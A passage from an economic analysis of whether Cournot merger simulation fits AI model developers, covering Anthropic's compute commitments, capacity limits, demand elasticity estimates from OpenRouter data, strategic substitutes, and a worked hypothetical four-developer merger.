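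Which rule fits AI better depends on what a developer does when its chips are fully used. The random rule fits better if the developer turns away requests as they arrive, while Kreps and Scheinkman's rule fits better if it reserves capacity for customers with large contracts, who probably value it most.

### What has Anthropic committed to?

Compute contracts could serve as the first stage. Anthropic's share offering made its contracts public, but reports of the total range from $518 billion to $900.9 billion because they count different things.

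The lowest figure, $518 billion, comes from a confidential draft of the prospectus. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters story from September 2026, describes it as expected spending with six partners over about a decade. Up to $84.5 billion of it is for SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok models, and Anthropic can cancel most of that amount. About 80% of the total is non-cancellable or payable regardless of use.

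Tully's $630 billion covers seven contracts in the public prospectus of October 26. Kahn reports at least $475 billion in cloud purchases, and as much as $750 billion with chip leases included. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts all compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that by June 30 Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Mowshowitz's total is probably the sum of these leases and Kahn's $475 billion.

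The November 2 update puts the total at $895.4 billion. This is the broadest count, covering purchases and leases, short-term commitments, leases that have not started and deals signed after September 30. It excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). A November 10 update raised the total to $900.9 billion.

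The table lists the largest suppliers. The first three rows show the terms in the November 2 update, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The last two rows are from the September draft.

| Supplier | Amount in $ billions | Period | Can Anthropic avoid paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | at least 121.3 | April 2026 to July 2033 | No, it pays any shortfall |
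| Amazon | at least 110.0 | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | at least 44.9 | November 2026 to June 2033 | Only if Microsoft breaches the contract or does not deliver |
| Broadcom-related equipment leases | about 161.2 | | Mostly no |
| SpaceXAI | up to 84.5 | to 2029 | Mostly yes, with 90 days' notice |

The three cloud minimums add up to $276.2 billion, or 31% of the $895.4 billion. Some of Anthropic's power contracts run for 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), $70.7 billion of the latest total is due within 12 months of September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030.

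These contracts resemble Kreps and Scheinkman's first stage in an important way. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the company must arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will earn. But the model leaves out uncertainty about demand, which Amodei called hard to forecast. He said Anthropic plans for a growth scenario near the 10th percentile so that it can still pay if sales disappoint.

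The model also needs a maximum on sales, whereas the contracts set a minimum payment. Because a developer owes that minimum anyway, using the chips already under contract costs it little extra, but it can still rent more. Its sales are capped only if capacity is scarce. The draft prospectus offers some evidence of scarcity, because it told investors that demand would probably exceed supply and that the main limit would be "the availability of compute".

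### What happens to cost at the limit?

An extra request costs little until a developer's contracted chips are full. After that, it has to find more chips at short notice.

Anthropic seems to have reached that point in the third quarter of 2026. Its revenue rose by $5.4 billion over the previous quarter, but its compute and infrastructure costs rose by $4.3 billion. Each extra dollar of revenue came with about 80 cents of extra compute cost, compared with an average of 48 cents in the second quarter. According to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), the quarter's expensive short-term compute turned an operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million.

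These figures suggest a steep rise in cost but do not measure it, because they include research and training and do not give the price of a chip-hour. Anthropic estimates that price cuts also reduced revenue by about $600 million. Without those cuts, the extra compute cost would have been about 72 cents per extra dollar of revenue.

A marginal cost that rises at capacity easily satisfies the second condition, but it makes the markup rule harder to interpret. At a price of $6 and sales of 4 trillion tokens each, the rule gives A and B a marginal cost of $2. That equals the cost of renting capacity, but serving one more token costs nothing when there is spare capacity and may cost far more than $2 when there is none. The rule gives the right long-run cost here only because the developers chose the right capacity for today's demand.

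### How firm is the limit?

Developers can move chips between research and serving customers. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, by Kahn's account, and about $6.5 billion on other compute, most of it for research and training. If the same chips suit both uses, moving a tenth of that other compute to serving customers would increase serving capacity by about 27%. Serving customers therefore has an opportunity cost even on chips Anthropic has already paid for, because each request takes time away from research.

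Capacity can also move between competitors. SpaceXAI and Google train models that compete with Anthropic's, and both rent computing capacity to Anthropic, whereas each firm in Kreps and Scheinkman's model builds its own. The third quarter also shows that a developer can add a large amount of capacity within months if it is willing to pay more.

The outcome depends on how much more short-term capacity costs than contracted capacity. In the example of A and B, each has capacity for 4 trillion tokens and the price is $6. If A can rent extra chips at short notice for $4 per million tokens, it can charge slightly less than $6 and win all 8 trillion tokens of demand. It serves half from its own capacity and half from the rented chips, and earns nearly $8 million a day more. The Cournot price holds only if short-term capacity costs at least $6, three times the contract price. If it costs less, competition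 pushes the price down, and if it costs no more than contracted capacity, the price falls to $2, as Bertrand argued.

At Anthropic's reported 85% margin, serving another $100 of sales would cost only $45 even if chips cost three times the contract price. So it should have been profitable for Anthropic or a competitor to rent chips and undercut the others. Either they could not rent enough chips, or a slightly lower price would not have won many of their rivals' customers.

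### Is there one product with one price?

Good evidence supports the second explanation. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied prices and usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives app developers access to hundreds of models, and usage by business customers of Microsoft's Azure cloud. They found that open models, which anyone can download and run, cost about 90% less than closed models with similar benchmark scores. Yet open models accounted for less than 30% of tokens, which would be hard to explain if customers saw the two as interchangeable.

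Prices also do not behave as they would in Cournot's model, where they move whenever total quantity changes. Most closed models kept their launch price for as long as they were on sale, and new versions often started at about the same price as the old ones. Weighted by usage, prices changed in 0.9% of weeks for closed models and 10.5% for open models. This evidence predates the price cuts of 2026, which show that closed developers sometimes respond to competition by lowering prices.

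New releases give some evidence of which products compete. When Anthropic released a new Sonnet model, it took users mainly from earlier Sonnets and had little effect on other developers' models. Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 also succeeded without immediately drawing users from other models. But these short-run responses to new products don't show what customers would do if a merged developer raised its prices. Over all of 2025, Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share on OpenRouter at some point.

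An early analysis by Fradkin (2025) found that apps commonly used several models at once, which would make switching easy. Demirer and colleagues later found that the share of Azure customers using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025, but most of these customers still sent over 90% of their usage to a single model. They think these customers were mostly experimenting. Still, a customer that has tried a second model may find it easier to move. Sacra reports that companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and shift work between them as new models come out. It also reports that Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product, a switch that had little to do with price.

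Young software companies are overrepresented among OpenRouter's customers, and the Azure data don't include Anthropic's or Google's models. But the price gaps are so large that a different sample would probably still show them.

Cournot's single-product model fits better further down the supply chain, among companies that run open models for others. More than 20 of them may offer the same model, and they change prices often. But their services still differ in speed, with some providers more than five times as fast as the slowest one offering the same model.

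A quantity model can still apply when developers sell different products. *On the Relationship Between Quantity Precommitment and Cournot Games* extends the two-stage model to firms whose products differ. It shows that, under conditions that cover commonly used demand curves, any equilibrium of the two-stage game is also an equilibrium of a Cournot game with a separate price for each product. The evidence does rule out the simpler Cournot model with a single price for all products, which treats any two developers with the same market shares as equally close competitors.

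### Prices that buyers negotiate

Some customers also don't pay the published price. Kahn reports that Anthropic has been moving large customers onto non-cancellable, multi-year contracts with a minimum spend and discounted tokens. At the end of September 2026, it had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than three months' sales, so most of its business does not yet depend on such contracts. But five customers brought in about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of the year, and customers that large have a strong incentive to bargain.

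A developer that negotiates separately with each customer can give one a discount without lowering the price for the rest, so it has less reason to limit its output than a firm in Cournot's model. *Bertrand and the long run* (Burguet and Sákovics, 2016) analyses a market in which firms offer each customer a personal price. When their capacity is fixed, the firms behave as if they had no control over the price. When they choose their capacity in advance, they invest too little, but the outcome is still more competitive than Cournot's. The result doesn't depend on which customers are served when a seller runs out, so it avoids Davidson and Deneckere's objection.

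A Cournot simulation could therefore overstate the markup on large contracts, and an authority may learn little from the published price about what customers with those contracts pay.

### Mergers between sellers with limited capacity

Bos and Marini (2022), in *Oligopoly Pricing*, work out how a merger affects prices when firms sell the same product, set prices and have fixed capacity. If total capacity is small relative to demand, every firm sells out at the price that clears the market. If capacity is so large that the largest firm's rivals could serve everyone at marginal cost, the price equals marginal cost. Between these two cases, prices keep moving within a range. A merger raises prices only if the merged firm is larger than any firm was before and the market is in this intermediate case after the merger.

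Suppose three developers called Large, Middle and Small have capacities of 4, 3 and 2 trillion tokens a day. Demand is P = 14 − Q, and serving a token costs nothing. They sell all 9 trillion at $5. The table compares Bos and Marini's model with a Cournot simulation, in which the markup rule implies marginal costs of $1, $2 and $3.

| Merger | Rise in HHI | Price with fixed capacity | Price in a Cournot simulation |
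|---|---|---|---|
| None | | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Middle and Small | 1,481 | $5.00 | $5.67 |
| Large and Small | 1,975 | $5.04 to $5.50 | $5.67 |
| Large and Middle | 2,963 | $5.14 to $6.00 | $6.00 |

Middle and Small together can serve 5 trillion tokens. If they merged and charged more than $5, Large would still sell its 4 trillion, and the merged firm would lose at least as much from lower sales as it gained from the higher price. Their merger would therefore not affect the price, even though it is far above the threshold in the U.S. guidelines. If Large and Middle merged, they would have a reason to charge more, because they would earn $36 million a day at $6 with some capacity idle, compared with $35 million at $5.

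The analysis so far holds capacity fixed, but a merged firm can let contracts expire. If A and B merge with 4 trillion tokens of capacity each, the merged firm at first sells 7 trillion at $7 and leaves the rest idle. When it renews its contracts, it takes only enough capacity for 6 trillion and charges $8, the price that Cournot's model predicted. With contracts that run until 2033 or later, the increase from $7 to $8 could take years. But if using spare chips for research is worth $2 per million tokens to the firm, it will move them to research and charge $8 immediately.

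In a growing market, a merger may do harm by preventing firms from adding capacity. Suppose demand rises to P = 16 − Q before A and B can add chips. Each still sells 4 trillion tokens a day, and the price rises to $8. The markup rule now gives a marginal cost of $4, which is too high because it includes the effect of scarce capacity on the price. A simulation using that cost would predict that a merger raises the price to $10. In fact, the merged firm would at first do best to keep selling 8 trillion tokens at $8, so an authority that compared prices just before and just after the merger would see no change. If A and B had stayed separate, they would eventually have expanded to a total of 9.3 trillion tokens, and the price would have fallen to $6.67. The merged firm would instead eventually cut its capacity to 7 trillion and charge $9.

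## Does an AI developer cut back when a rival expands?

In the Toronto example, the two firms outside the merger replaced two thirds of the output that the merged firm withdrew. Rivals respond this way when Farrell and Shapiro's first condition holds. A developer that violated it would cut its own output when the merged firm did, and the price would rise further.

In 1985, the economists Jeremy Bulow, John Geanakoplos and Paul Klemperer called outputs strategic substitutes if an increase by one firm reduces what another gains by expanding, and strategic complements if it increases that gain. The first condition therefore requires outputs to be strategic substitutes. Prices are usually strategic complements, because a firm has more reason to cut its price when a rival has cut its own.

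### How large can a developer be?

The first condition can fail for a large developer if the demand curve flattens quickly as output grows. If demand has a constant elasticity e, the condition fails when the developer's market share exceeds e/(1 + e).

To derive this limit, write demand as P = kQ^(−1/e), where k is a constant. Then

P′ = −P/(eQ) and P″ = (1 + e)P/(e²Q²).

Putting these into the first condition, P′ + qP″ < 0, and dividing by P/(eQ) gives

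(q/Q) × (1 + e)/e < 1, or q/Q < e/(1 + e).

In the Cournot model, with a demand elasticity of 0.5, a developer cuts output when a rival expands only if its own market share is below 33%. This limit rises to 50% at an elasticity of 1 and 67% at an elasticity of 2.

For example, suppose customers spend $32 million a day whatever the price (a demand elasticity of 1), and developer A has a marginal cost of $2 per million tokens. If B sells qB trillion tokens a day, A's best reply is to sell 4√qB − qB trillion.

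| B's output | A's best reply | A's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 75% |
| 2 | 3.66 | 65% |
| 4 | 4.00 | 50% |
| 6 | 3.80 | 39% |
| 9 | 3.00 | 25% |

While A has more than half the market, it expands when B does. Below half, it cuts back.

Whether a developer cuts back when a rival expands can change the effect of a merger between other firms. Suppose a large developer sells 6 trillion tokens a day at a marginal cost of $2 per million tokens, two small ones sell 2 trillion each at a marginal cost of $4, and customers spend $50 million a day whatever the price. The price is then $5. If the small developers merge without saving any costs, they cut their joint output from 4 trillion to 2.8 trillion. The large developer also cuts back, to 5.6 trillion, and the price rises to $6. If the demand curve were instead a straight line with the same slope at the starting point, the large developer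 would expand to 6.7 trillion and the price would rise only to $5.33.

The share test for the external effect also gives a different answer when demand has constant elasticity. With straight-line demand, the large developer's λ is 1, so the merging firms pass because their 40% share is below its 60%. With constant elasticity, λ is 1 − s(1 + e)/e for a firm with share s and flat marginal cost, which is −0.2 here. The merging firms fail because their 40% share is above 60% × (−0.2), or −12%. The price test still works, because the large developer changes its output in the same direction as the merged firm.

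The limit applies only to demand with constant elasticity. The condition holds at any share if the demand curve is a straight line, or if every extra dollar of price reduces sales by the same percentage. An authority that doesn't know the curvature of demand can treat a share above the limit as a warning sign, but not as proof that the condition fails.

### How much does demand respond to price?

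The elasticity in this formula measures how total sales respond when all developers' token prices change. If only one developer raises its price, its customers can switch to another, so demand for a single model responds more strongly. Almost all published estimates are for single models.

Demirer and colleagues compared companies that run the same open model and found that a 1% lower price was associated with 1.11% more tokens. Part of this response may come from OpenRouter's software, which considers price when choosing a provider for a customer. Demirer and colleagues say the elasticity for the whole market is substantially smaller in the short run, but could be larger once firms have time to decide how much AI to use.

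Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, used OpenRouter data to estimate demand for individual model versions. Comparing versions with different prices gave an elasticity of about 0.7. This is probably too low, because expensive models may have advantages that benchmarks miss. It is also hard to reconcile with profit maximization, since a developer facing an elasticity below 1 could raise its price and earn more revenue from fewer tokens. The estimate was 0.87, with a range of 0.36 to 1.49, when the paper used changes in each version's own price and allowed for customers who switch slowly. Developers' margins implied an elasticity of 1.4 to 1.9.

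A large price cut in 2026 gives another estimate of elasticity. On July 30, OpenAI cut the list price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest version, by about 80% and that of the mid-range Terra by 20%. OpenRouter customers were already getting a temporary 50% discount on both, so they paid 90% less for Luna and 60% less for Terra until mid-August. According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, daily use rose 13.8-fold for Luna and 5.6-fold for Terra. If price caused the whole increase, the elasticities would be about 1.1 and 1.9. But both models were less than three weeks old when the discount began, so their use was probably growing anyway. In the six days after the discount ended, combined daily use was 38% higher than during it.

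*State of AI* (2026) reports a much weaker relationship across models on OpenRouter, where a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of price from that of quality, so it is a poor measure of either elasticity.

The price elasticity of the whole market can be calculated from Zhang and colleagues' demand model. If every paid model became 1% more expensive, customers in the demand model could switch only to the remaining options, mainly free versions and small models, which had 19% of tokens in spring 2026. The market elasticity is therefore 19% of the price coefficient, or 0.13 to 0.36 for coefficients of 0.69 to 1.87. The true elasticity is probably higher, because this calculation leaves out customers who would use less AI altogether. Zhang and colleagues also tried to measure whether customers use more tokens per request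 when tokens are cheaper, but could not determine whether the effect was positive or negative.

Long-run growth in traffic does not establish the price elasticity of demand. OpenRouter's weekly traffic rose from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, while prices adjusted for quality fell by about 70% a year. If lower prices explained all of this growth, the elasticity would be about 3, but better models, new uses and OpenRouter's own popularity also increased traffic.

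A short-run market elasticity from about 0.1 to 1 is therefore plausible, and the corresponding limit on a developer's share ranges from about 10% to 50%.

### Which developers might be above the limit?

Rearranging the formula shows that a developer with share s satisfies the condition only if the market elasticity exceeds s/(1 − s). The table applies this threshold to shares on OpenRouter, using revenue figures from Zhang and colleagues and token figures from Demirer and colleagues and from OpenRouter.

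| Developer | Measure | Share | Elasticity must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Revenue, 2024 to 2026 | about 33% to 67% | 0.5 to 2 |
| Anthropic | Tokens, peak in early 2025 | 50% | 1 |
| Google | Tokens, mid-2025 | just over 40% | about 0.7 |
| OpenAI | Tokens, July to August 2026 | 12.4% | 0.14 |

On this platform, Anthropic is the developer most likely to violate the condition. It had the highest revenue in 106 of the 116 weeks that Zhang and colleagues examined. OpenAI would satisfy the condition at nearly any plausible elasticity, but its share on the platform excludes ChatGPT subscriptions.

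OpenRouter also leaves out large negotiated contracts, and there is no complete set of revenue shares for the market. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion was less than a third of the total only if the market's other developers together earned more than $33.9 billion.

A developer with a modest overall share can still exceed the limit in a narrower market. Demirer and colleagues found HHIs of 3,000 to 5,000 for programming, health and marketing, and close to 8,000 for translation. The largest firm's percentage share is at least the HHI divided by 100, so the leading developer in translation had a share of nearly 80% or more. The elasticity would have to be about 4 for that developer to satisfy the condition. Demirer and colleagues caution that these categories are not necessarily antitrust markets.

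An authority that knows a developer's margin can check the limit without estimating the elasticity. By the markup rule, the margin as a fraction of price is m = s/e. Substituting e = s/m into the limit gives

s + m < 1.

A developer cuts back when a rival expands only if its market share and margin add up to less than 100%. Its share must therefore be below 70% at OpenAI's estimated margin of 30%, and below 15% at the 85% margin reported for Anthropic.

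As with the markup test, the answer can be wrong if product differences account for part of the margin, or if the margin is measured over average cost. A high margin is therefore a reason to investigate the shape of demand but does not show that a developer would expand when its rivals do.

### What happened when rivals cut prices?

OpenAI's discounts took customers from other developers. Terra and Luna's combined share of OpenRouter tokens rose from 0.7% to 7.8%, while other developers lost 5.3 percentage points and other OpenAI models lost 1.9. This is stronger evidence of competition between developers than the model launches discussed earlier.

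Most other developers nevertheless sold more tokens than before, because total use was growing. Anthropic was an exception, but even a fall in its sales would not show that it had reacted as Cournot's model predicts. In the model, a developer sells less because it has less to gain from expanding, whereas Anthropic's customers may have left while its prices stayed the same.

Developers may also respond to a price cut with one of their own. Willison, a software developer who writes about new models, found in late 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna had the same price, $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. Price matching could explain this, and it would make the two developers' outputs rise together. But Google had scheduled the price of two Gemini 4 models to double on December 1, so prices were not all moving in the same direction.

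The reasons for OpenAI's July price cuts are also disputed. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) cites competition from cheaper Chinese models and customers' growing interest in price. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* emphasizes efficiency gains, with a 20% reduction in serving cost and an improvement of more than 15% in token generation. If those gains are separate, together they reduce cost by about 30%, which could explain the 20% price cut for Terra but not the 80% cut for Luna.

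### Why growing demand hides the response

When demand grows, developers can expand together even if each would cut back in response to the other's expansion. Suppose A and B face P = 14 − Q and each sells 4 trillion tokens a day. If demand rises to P = 16 − Q, each sells 4.67 trillion. A's reaction curve still has a slope of −1/2, so with demand held fixed, A would sell half a trillion fewer tokens if B sold an extra trillion. Someone who saw only the sales figures might wrongly conclude that A would sell an extra trillion too.

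Announcements of new capacity have the same problem. OpenAI and Anthropic have both committed to far more computing capacity in 2026, but both expected demand to grow, so their expansion doesn't rule out that one holds back when the other expands. According to Tunguz in *There's not enough AI*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in July that the company would spend $220 billion that year and still be unable to meet demand. If chips are scarce, one developer's order can also leave fewer for the others, which would reduce their capacity whatever the shape of demand.

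Model releases are so frequent that their effects overlap. Zhang and colleagues found that an existing version's share of revenue fell by about 23% in the four weeks after a rival released a comparable model, and by 21% in the few periods without such a release. They therefore tracked which models gained the lost share. Newer models from rivals took about four fifths of the share that a leading model lost over its first year.

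This seems to conflict with Demirer and colleagues' finding that launches rarely take users from other developers. But they measured token counts within 20 days of a launch, while Zhang and colleagues measured shares over a year in which the market's revenue grew about twelvefold. A model can keep its existing users and still lose most of its share if new customers choose something else. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* suggests that older models may keep users because testing a replacement is expensive or customers have built their applications around one model.

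To measure a reaction curve, an authority would need an event that changed one developer's output without affecting demand for the others, such as a delayed chip delivery or a long outage. It could then compare rivals' prices and available capacity before and after the event. Sales alone would not be enough, because customers who couldn't use one service would switch to a rival's even if the rival had not changed its plans.

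### Training more when a rival does

A developer can sell less when a rival expands and still spend more on its next model. The first condition concerns only output, so it doesn't predict that spending.

In Zhang and colleagues' model, a rival's advance usually makes a small improvement less valuable to a developer, because the developer has fewer customers who would benefit. If better rival models reduce a developer's share from 27% to 20%, the value of a small improvement falls by about a fifth. The effect reverses only when the developer's share is above 68%.

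A large improvement can still be worthwhile. For a developer with 27% of the market, moving 0.3 standard deviations ahead of its rivals in capability raises its share to 46%, while falling equally far behind lowers it to 14%. The possible gain is larger than the possible loss, so the developer does better by trying to jump ahead, or by saving its money, than by keeping pace.

Zhang and colleagues also simulated a race between two developers. When a release costs 0.4% to 0.8% of the market's annual revenue, the developers take turns, each releasing a model four to six times a year, one or two months after its rival. When a release costs 1% to 3%, no stable pattern of this kind emerges. At 4% to 6%, the developers take turns again, but each releases only once or twice a year.

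Actual releases are also close together. Anthropic released eight of the 30 leading models in the main part of the data, and the median one came a week after a rival's. If the rivals' 22 releases had been spread randomly over the period, the typical gap would have been nearly four weeks. Eight releases are a small sample, though, and the timing may be close because new chips or research methods reached several developers at once. Training also takes much longer than a week, so a developer responding this quickly can change when it releases a model but not whether it trains one.

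### Learning from users

A developer can learn where its model fails from users' requests and corrections. If it is allowed to use this data, selling more now can help it build a better or cheaper model later. Vipra and Korinek expect these advantages to grow as AI spreads through the economy.

Suppose A and B compete for two years. Demand is P = 14 − Q in both years, and each developer's marginal cost is $2 in the first. Each trillion tokens a day that a developer serves in the first year lowers its own marginal cost in the second by 30 cents. Each developer then sells 4.6 trillion tokens a day in the first year at a price of $4.81, compared with 4 trillion at $6 without the cost reduction.

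The slope of the reaction curve changes from −0.50 to −0.54, so each developer cuts back slightly more when the other expands. If B sells more this year, it will have lower costs next year and take some of A's customers, so A will benefit less from what it has learned. If each developer learned as much from the other's users as from its own, the slope would return to almost exactly −0.5. Some learning spreads this way, for example when a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one's answers.

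Learning also makes the markup rule misleading. In the first year, the rule gives a marginal cost of $0.22 when the actual figure is $2, because each developer accepts a lower price to learn more. A simulation based on the $0.22 figure would attribute the lower price to a low cost of serving customers rather than to investment in next year's model.

If current sales brought new customers to every developer, outputs could become strategic complements, meaning that a developer would expand when a rival did. But the effect would have to be very strong. In the example without learning, each trillion tokens a day sold this year would have to raise the price customers would pay next year by more than $2.12 per million tokens.

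There is little direct evidence of how much developers learn from users' data. Zhang and colleagues found that when a new model put a developer ahead of its leading competitors, the lead shrank by roughly 40% to 50% a year. If data from extra users were a decisive advantage, leads should last longer or grow. But the revenue gained from such a lead did not measurably decline within a year, so a temporary technical advantage may win customers who stay.

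## What would a Cournot simulation predict for a merger of two AI developers?

The prediction depends heavily on what the economist assumes about costs. In the example below, the starting price, market shares and demand elasticity are equally consistent with the merger lowering the price by about 1% and with it raising the price by 5% or more. We invented the data and did the calculations ourselves.

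Four hypothetical developers, North, East, South and West, sell interchangeable tokens at $15 per million. Together they sell 10 trillion tokens a day. Demand is P = 25 − Q, with P in dollars per million tokens and Q in trillions of tokens a day, so the elasticity at the current price is 15/10, or 1.5. East has 30% of the market and buys West, which has 15%. The merger creates no synergies. Combining their pre-merger shares raises the HHI from 2,750 to 3,650.

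### The prediction with constant marginal cost

Under the markup rule, each developer's margin is its market share divided by 1.5, which gives the marginal costs in the table. The merged firm closes West's operation and serves all its customers at East's lower cost. Outputs are in trillions of tokens a day.

| | Share before | Marginal cost | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 35% | $11.50 | 3.5 | 3.875 |
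| East | 30% | $12.00 | 3 | |
| South | 20% | $13.00 | 2 | 2.375 |
| West | 15% | $13.50 | 1.5 | |
| East and West merged | | $12.00 | | 3.375 |
| Whole market | 100% | | 10 | 9.625 |
| Price | | | $15 | $15.375 |

The price rises by 2.5%, which costs buyers $3.7 million a day. North and South gain $4.4 million. The merging firms gain only $0.1 million, plus whatever they save by training fewer models.

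The increase of 37.5 cents can be worked out without solving the whole model. If total output falls by y trillion tokens, the price rises by y dollars, and with constant marginal cost each of the three remaining developers sells y trillion more tokens. The net fall in output is West's 1.5 trillion tokens minus the 3y trillion that the others add, so y = 1.5 − 3y, which gives y = 0.375.

### The prediction with falling marginal cost

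Suppose each developer's cost of producing x units is cᵢx + dx², as in Amir's example of a merger from three firms to two. Each extra unit changes marginal cost by 2d and lowers the price by b. If k = d/b is −0.3, marginal cost falls 60% as fast as the price. If k is −0.6, it falls 120% as fast, which violates Farrell and Shapiro's second condition.

At its best output, each developer satisfies

P − cᵢ = (b + 2d)xᵢ.

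If total output falls by y, the price rises by by, and each remaining developer changes its output by y/(1 + 2k). With n developers before the merger and x as the output of the operation that closes,

y = x − (n − 1)y/(1 + 2k), or y = x(1 + 2k)/(n + 2k).

Multiplying y by b and dividing by the price gives the proportional change in price. Because bQ/P is one divided by the elasticity e, this equals

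(s/e) × (1 + 2k)/(n + 2k),

where s is the market share of the operation that closes, normally the smaller partner's. The formula applies only if k is zero or negative. If marginal cost rose with output, the merged firm would keep both operations running.

It also assumes that North and South can expand. If they have sold all their capacity, they still sell 5.5 trillion tokens between them. At the old joint output, the merged firm's marginal revenue is $10.50, or $1.50 below its constant marginal cost. Each trillion tokens it withdraws raises marginal revenue by $2, so it withdraws 0.75 trillion and the price rises by 75 cents. In general, the price rises by s/(2e).

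| Assumption about costs | Elasticity of 1 | Elasticity of 1.5 | Elasticity of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant marginal cost (k = 0) | +3.8% | +2.5% | +1.9% |
| Marginal cost falls 60% as fast as the price (k = −0.3) | +1.8% | +1.2% | +0.9% |
| Marginal cost falls 120% as fast as the price (k = −0.6) | −1.1% | −0.7% | −0.5% |
| Constant marginal cost, rivals sold out | +7.5% | +5.0% | +3.8% |

A higher elasticity makes every effect smaller but never changes its direction. The direction depends on whether k is above or below −0.5.

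The figure of −0.7% has two complications. The equilibrium is unstable when k is −0.6, as in the three-to-two merger. The fitted costs are also strange, because East's cost curve lies above West's at every output even though East sells more. An owner minimizing costs would therefore close East's operation, not West's. The price would then fall by 1.4%, but the merging firms' combined profit would drop from $4.5 million a day to $2.6 million, so it is unclear why they would merge.

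The sold-out case assumes that West's chips can run East's model. If they can't, and East's own chips are at capacity, the merged firm makes the most profit by selling only East's 3 trillion tokens, and the price rises by 10%.

### Why the other developers' shares don't matter

With constant marginal cost, the formula becomes s/(en), which doesn't contain North's or South's share. This agrees with the Reisinger and Zenger result mentioned earlier, from a 2025 working paper since published in the *RAND Journal of Economics*. They conclude that standard concentration measures are often misleading.

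In the example, a merger between West and any of the other three developers raises the price by 2.5%, but the HHI rises by 600 points if the partner is South, 900 if it is East and 1,050 if it is North. The price increase depends more on the number of rivals than on their sizes. If five developers shared the 55% of the market that North and South have now, a merger of East and West would still add 900 points to the HHI but would raise the price by only 1.4%.

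Rivals' sizes don't affect the predicted price increase because, with straight-line demand and constant marginal cost, large and small developers respond to a price rise by adding the same number of tokens. The result also holds for some other demand curves. For example, if the elasticity is 1.5 at every price, the increase is (s/e)/(n − 1 − 1/e), or 4.3%. But if developers' marginal costs change with output at different rates, the authority needs to know how easily each rival can expand.

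The cost saving needed to keep the price from rising doesn't depend on the other developers' shares either. *Concentration Thresholds for Horizontal Mergers* (Nocke and Whinston, 2022) expresses it as a percentage of the merging firms' average marginal cost. East and West need a saving of 16%, which would lower their marginal cost from an average of $12.50 per million tokens to $10.50. Moving West's customers to East's operation saves 50 cents, and the other $1.50 has to come from synergies. The required saving is 27% at an elasticity of 1 and 11% at an elasticity of 2.

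Nocke and Whinston consider savings of 5% or more unlikely in a typical merger, though they say there is little evidence on the question. If the merger of East and West reduced East's marginal cost by 5%, the price would still rise by 1.5%.

### How margins affect the prediction

An authority that has a developer's accounts but no estimate of the elasticity can use the markup rule to calculate the elasticity from the developer's margin. At an elasticity of 1.5, the rule implies margins of 10% to 23% for the four developers, below the 30% that Sevilla and colleagues estimated for OpenAI and far below the 85% reported for Anthropic.

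If North had a 30% margin, its 35% share would imply an elasticity of 1.17, and the merger would raise the price by 3.2% with constant marginal cost. If North had an 85% margin, the elasticity would be 0.41 and the price increase would be 9.1%. So an authority that used an average margin on inference, instead of the margin over marginal cost that the rule requires, could overstate the price increase by a factor of almost three.

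Other models have the same problem. In a working paper for the U.S. Federal Trade Commission, Panhans and Taragin compared models in which firms set prices, bid in auctions or bargain with buyers. Two common ways of obtaining the demand parameters gave markedly different predictions across the three models.

### Why the data cannot reveal the slope

All four cost assumptions fit the same price, shares and elasticity. In every case East's marginal cost is $12 at its current output of 3 trillion tokens, but the prediction also depends on its marginal cost at 3.4 trillion. Leonard and Zona warned about this gap in the data.

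*Enhancing the Merger Simulation Toolkit with ML/AI* (Chiang, Collison and colleagues, 2025) describes constant marginal cost (a slope of zero) as the standard case in the literature. It warns that strong assumptions about costs and competition may affect the predictions in important ways.

*Tools for Antitrust Practitioners* (Taragin and Sandfort, 2026) provides a free software package that simulates mergers under several types of competition. Its Cournot program assumes by default that marginal cost rises with output, according to R Documentation's *Multi-product Cournot/Stackelberg Calibration and Merger Simulation With Linear or Log-Linear Demand*. If marginal costs rise in proportion to output for East, West and their rivals, the merger raises the price by 2.1%.

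That is close to the 2.5% for constant marginal cost because two differences largely offset each other. The merged firm keeps both operations and cuts its output by only 0.44 trillion tokens instead of 1.125 trillion, because its marginal cost falls as it produces less. But its rivals replace only about a quarter of the cut instead of two thirds, because their marginal costs rise as they expand.

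Users can also enter capacity limits or their own cost curve, including one that falls. The program starts its search for the new equilibrium from today's quantities, so if there are several equilibria, it may find only one. The manual on CRAN, the archive that distributes the package, warns that needing so little data comes "at some cost", because the results are sensitive to the user's inputs.

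### Could more data reveal it?

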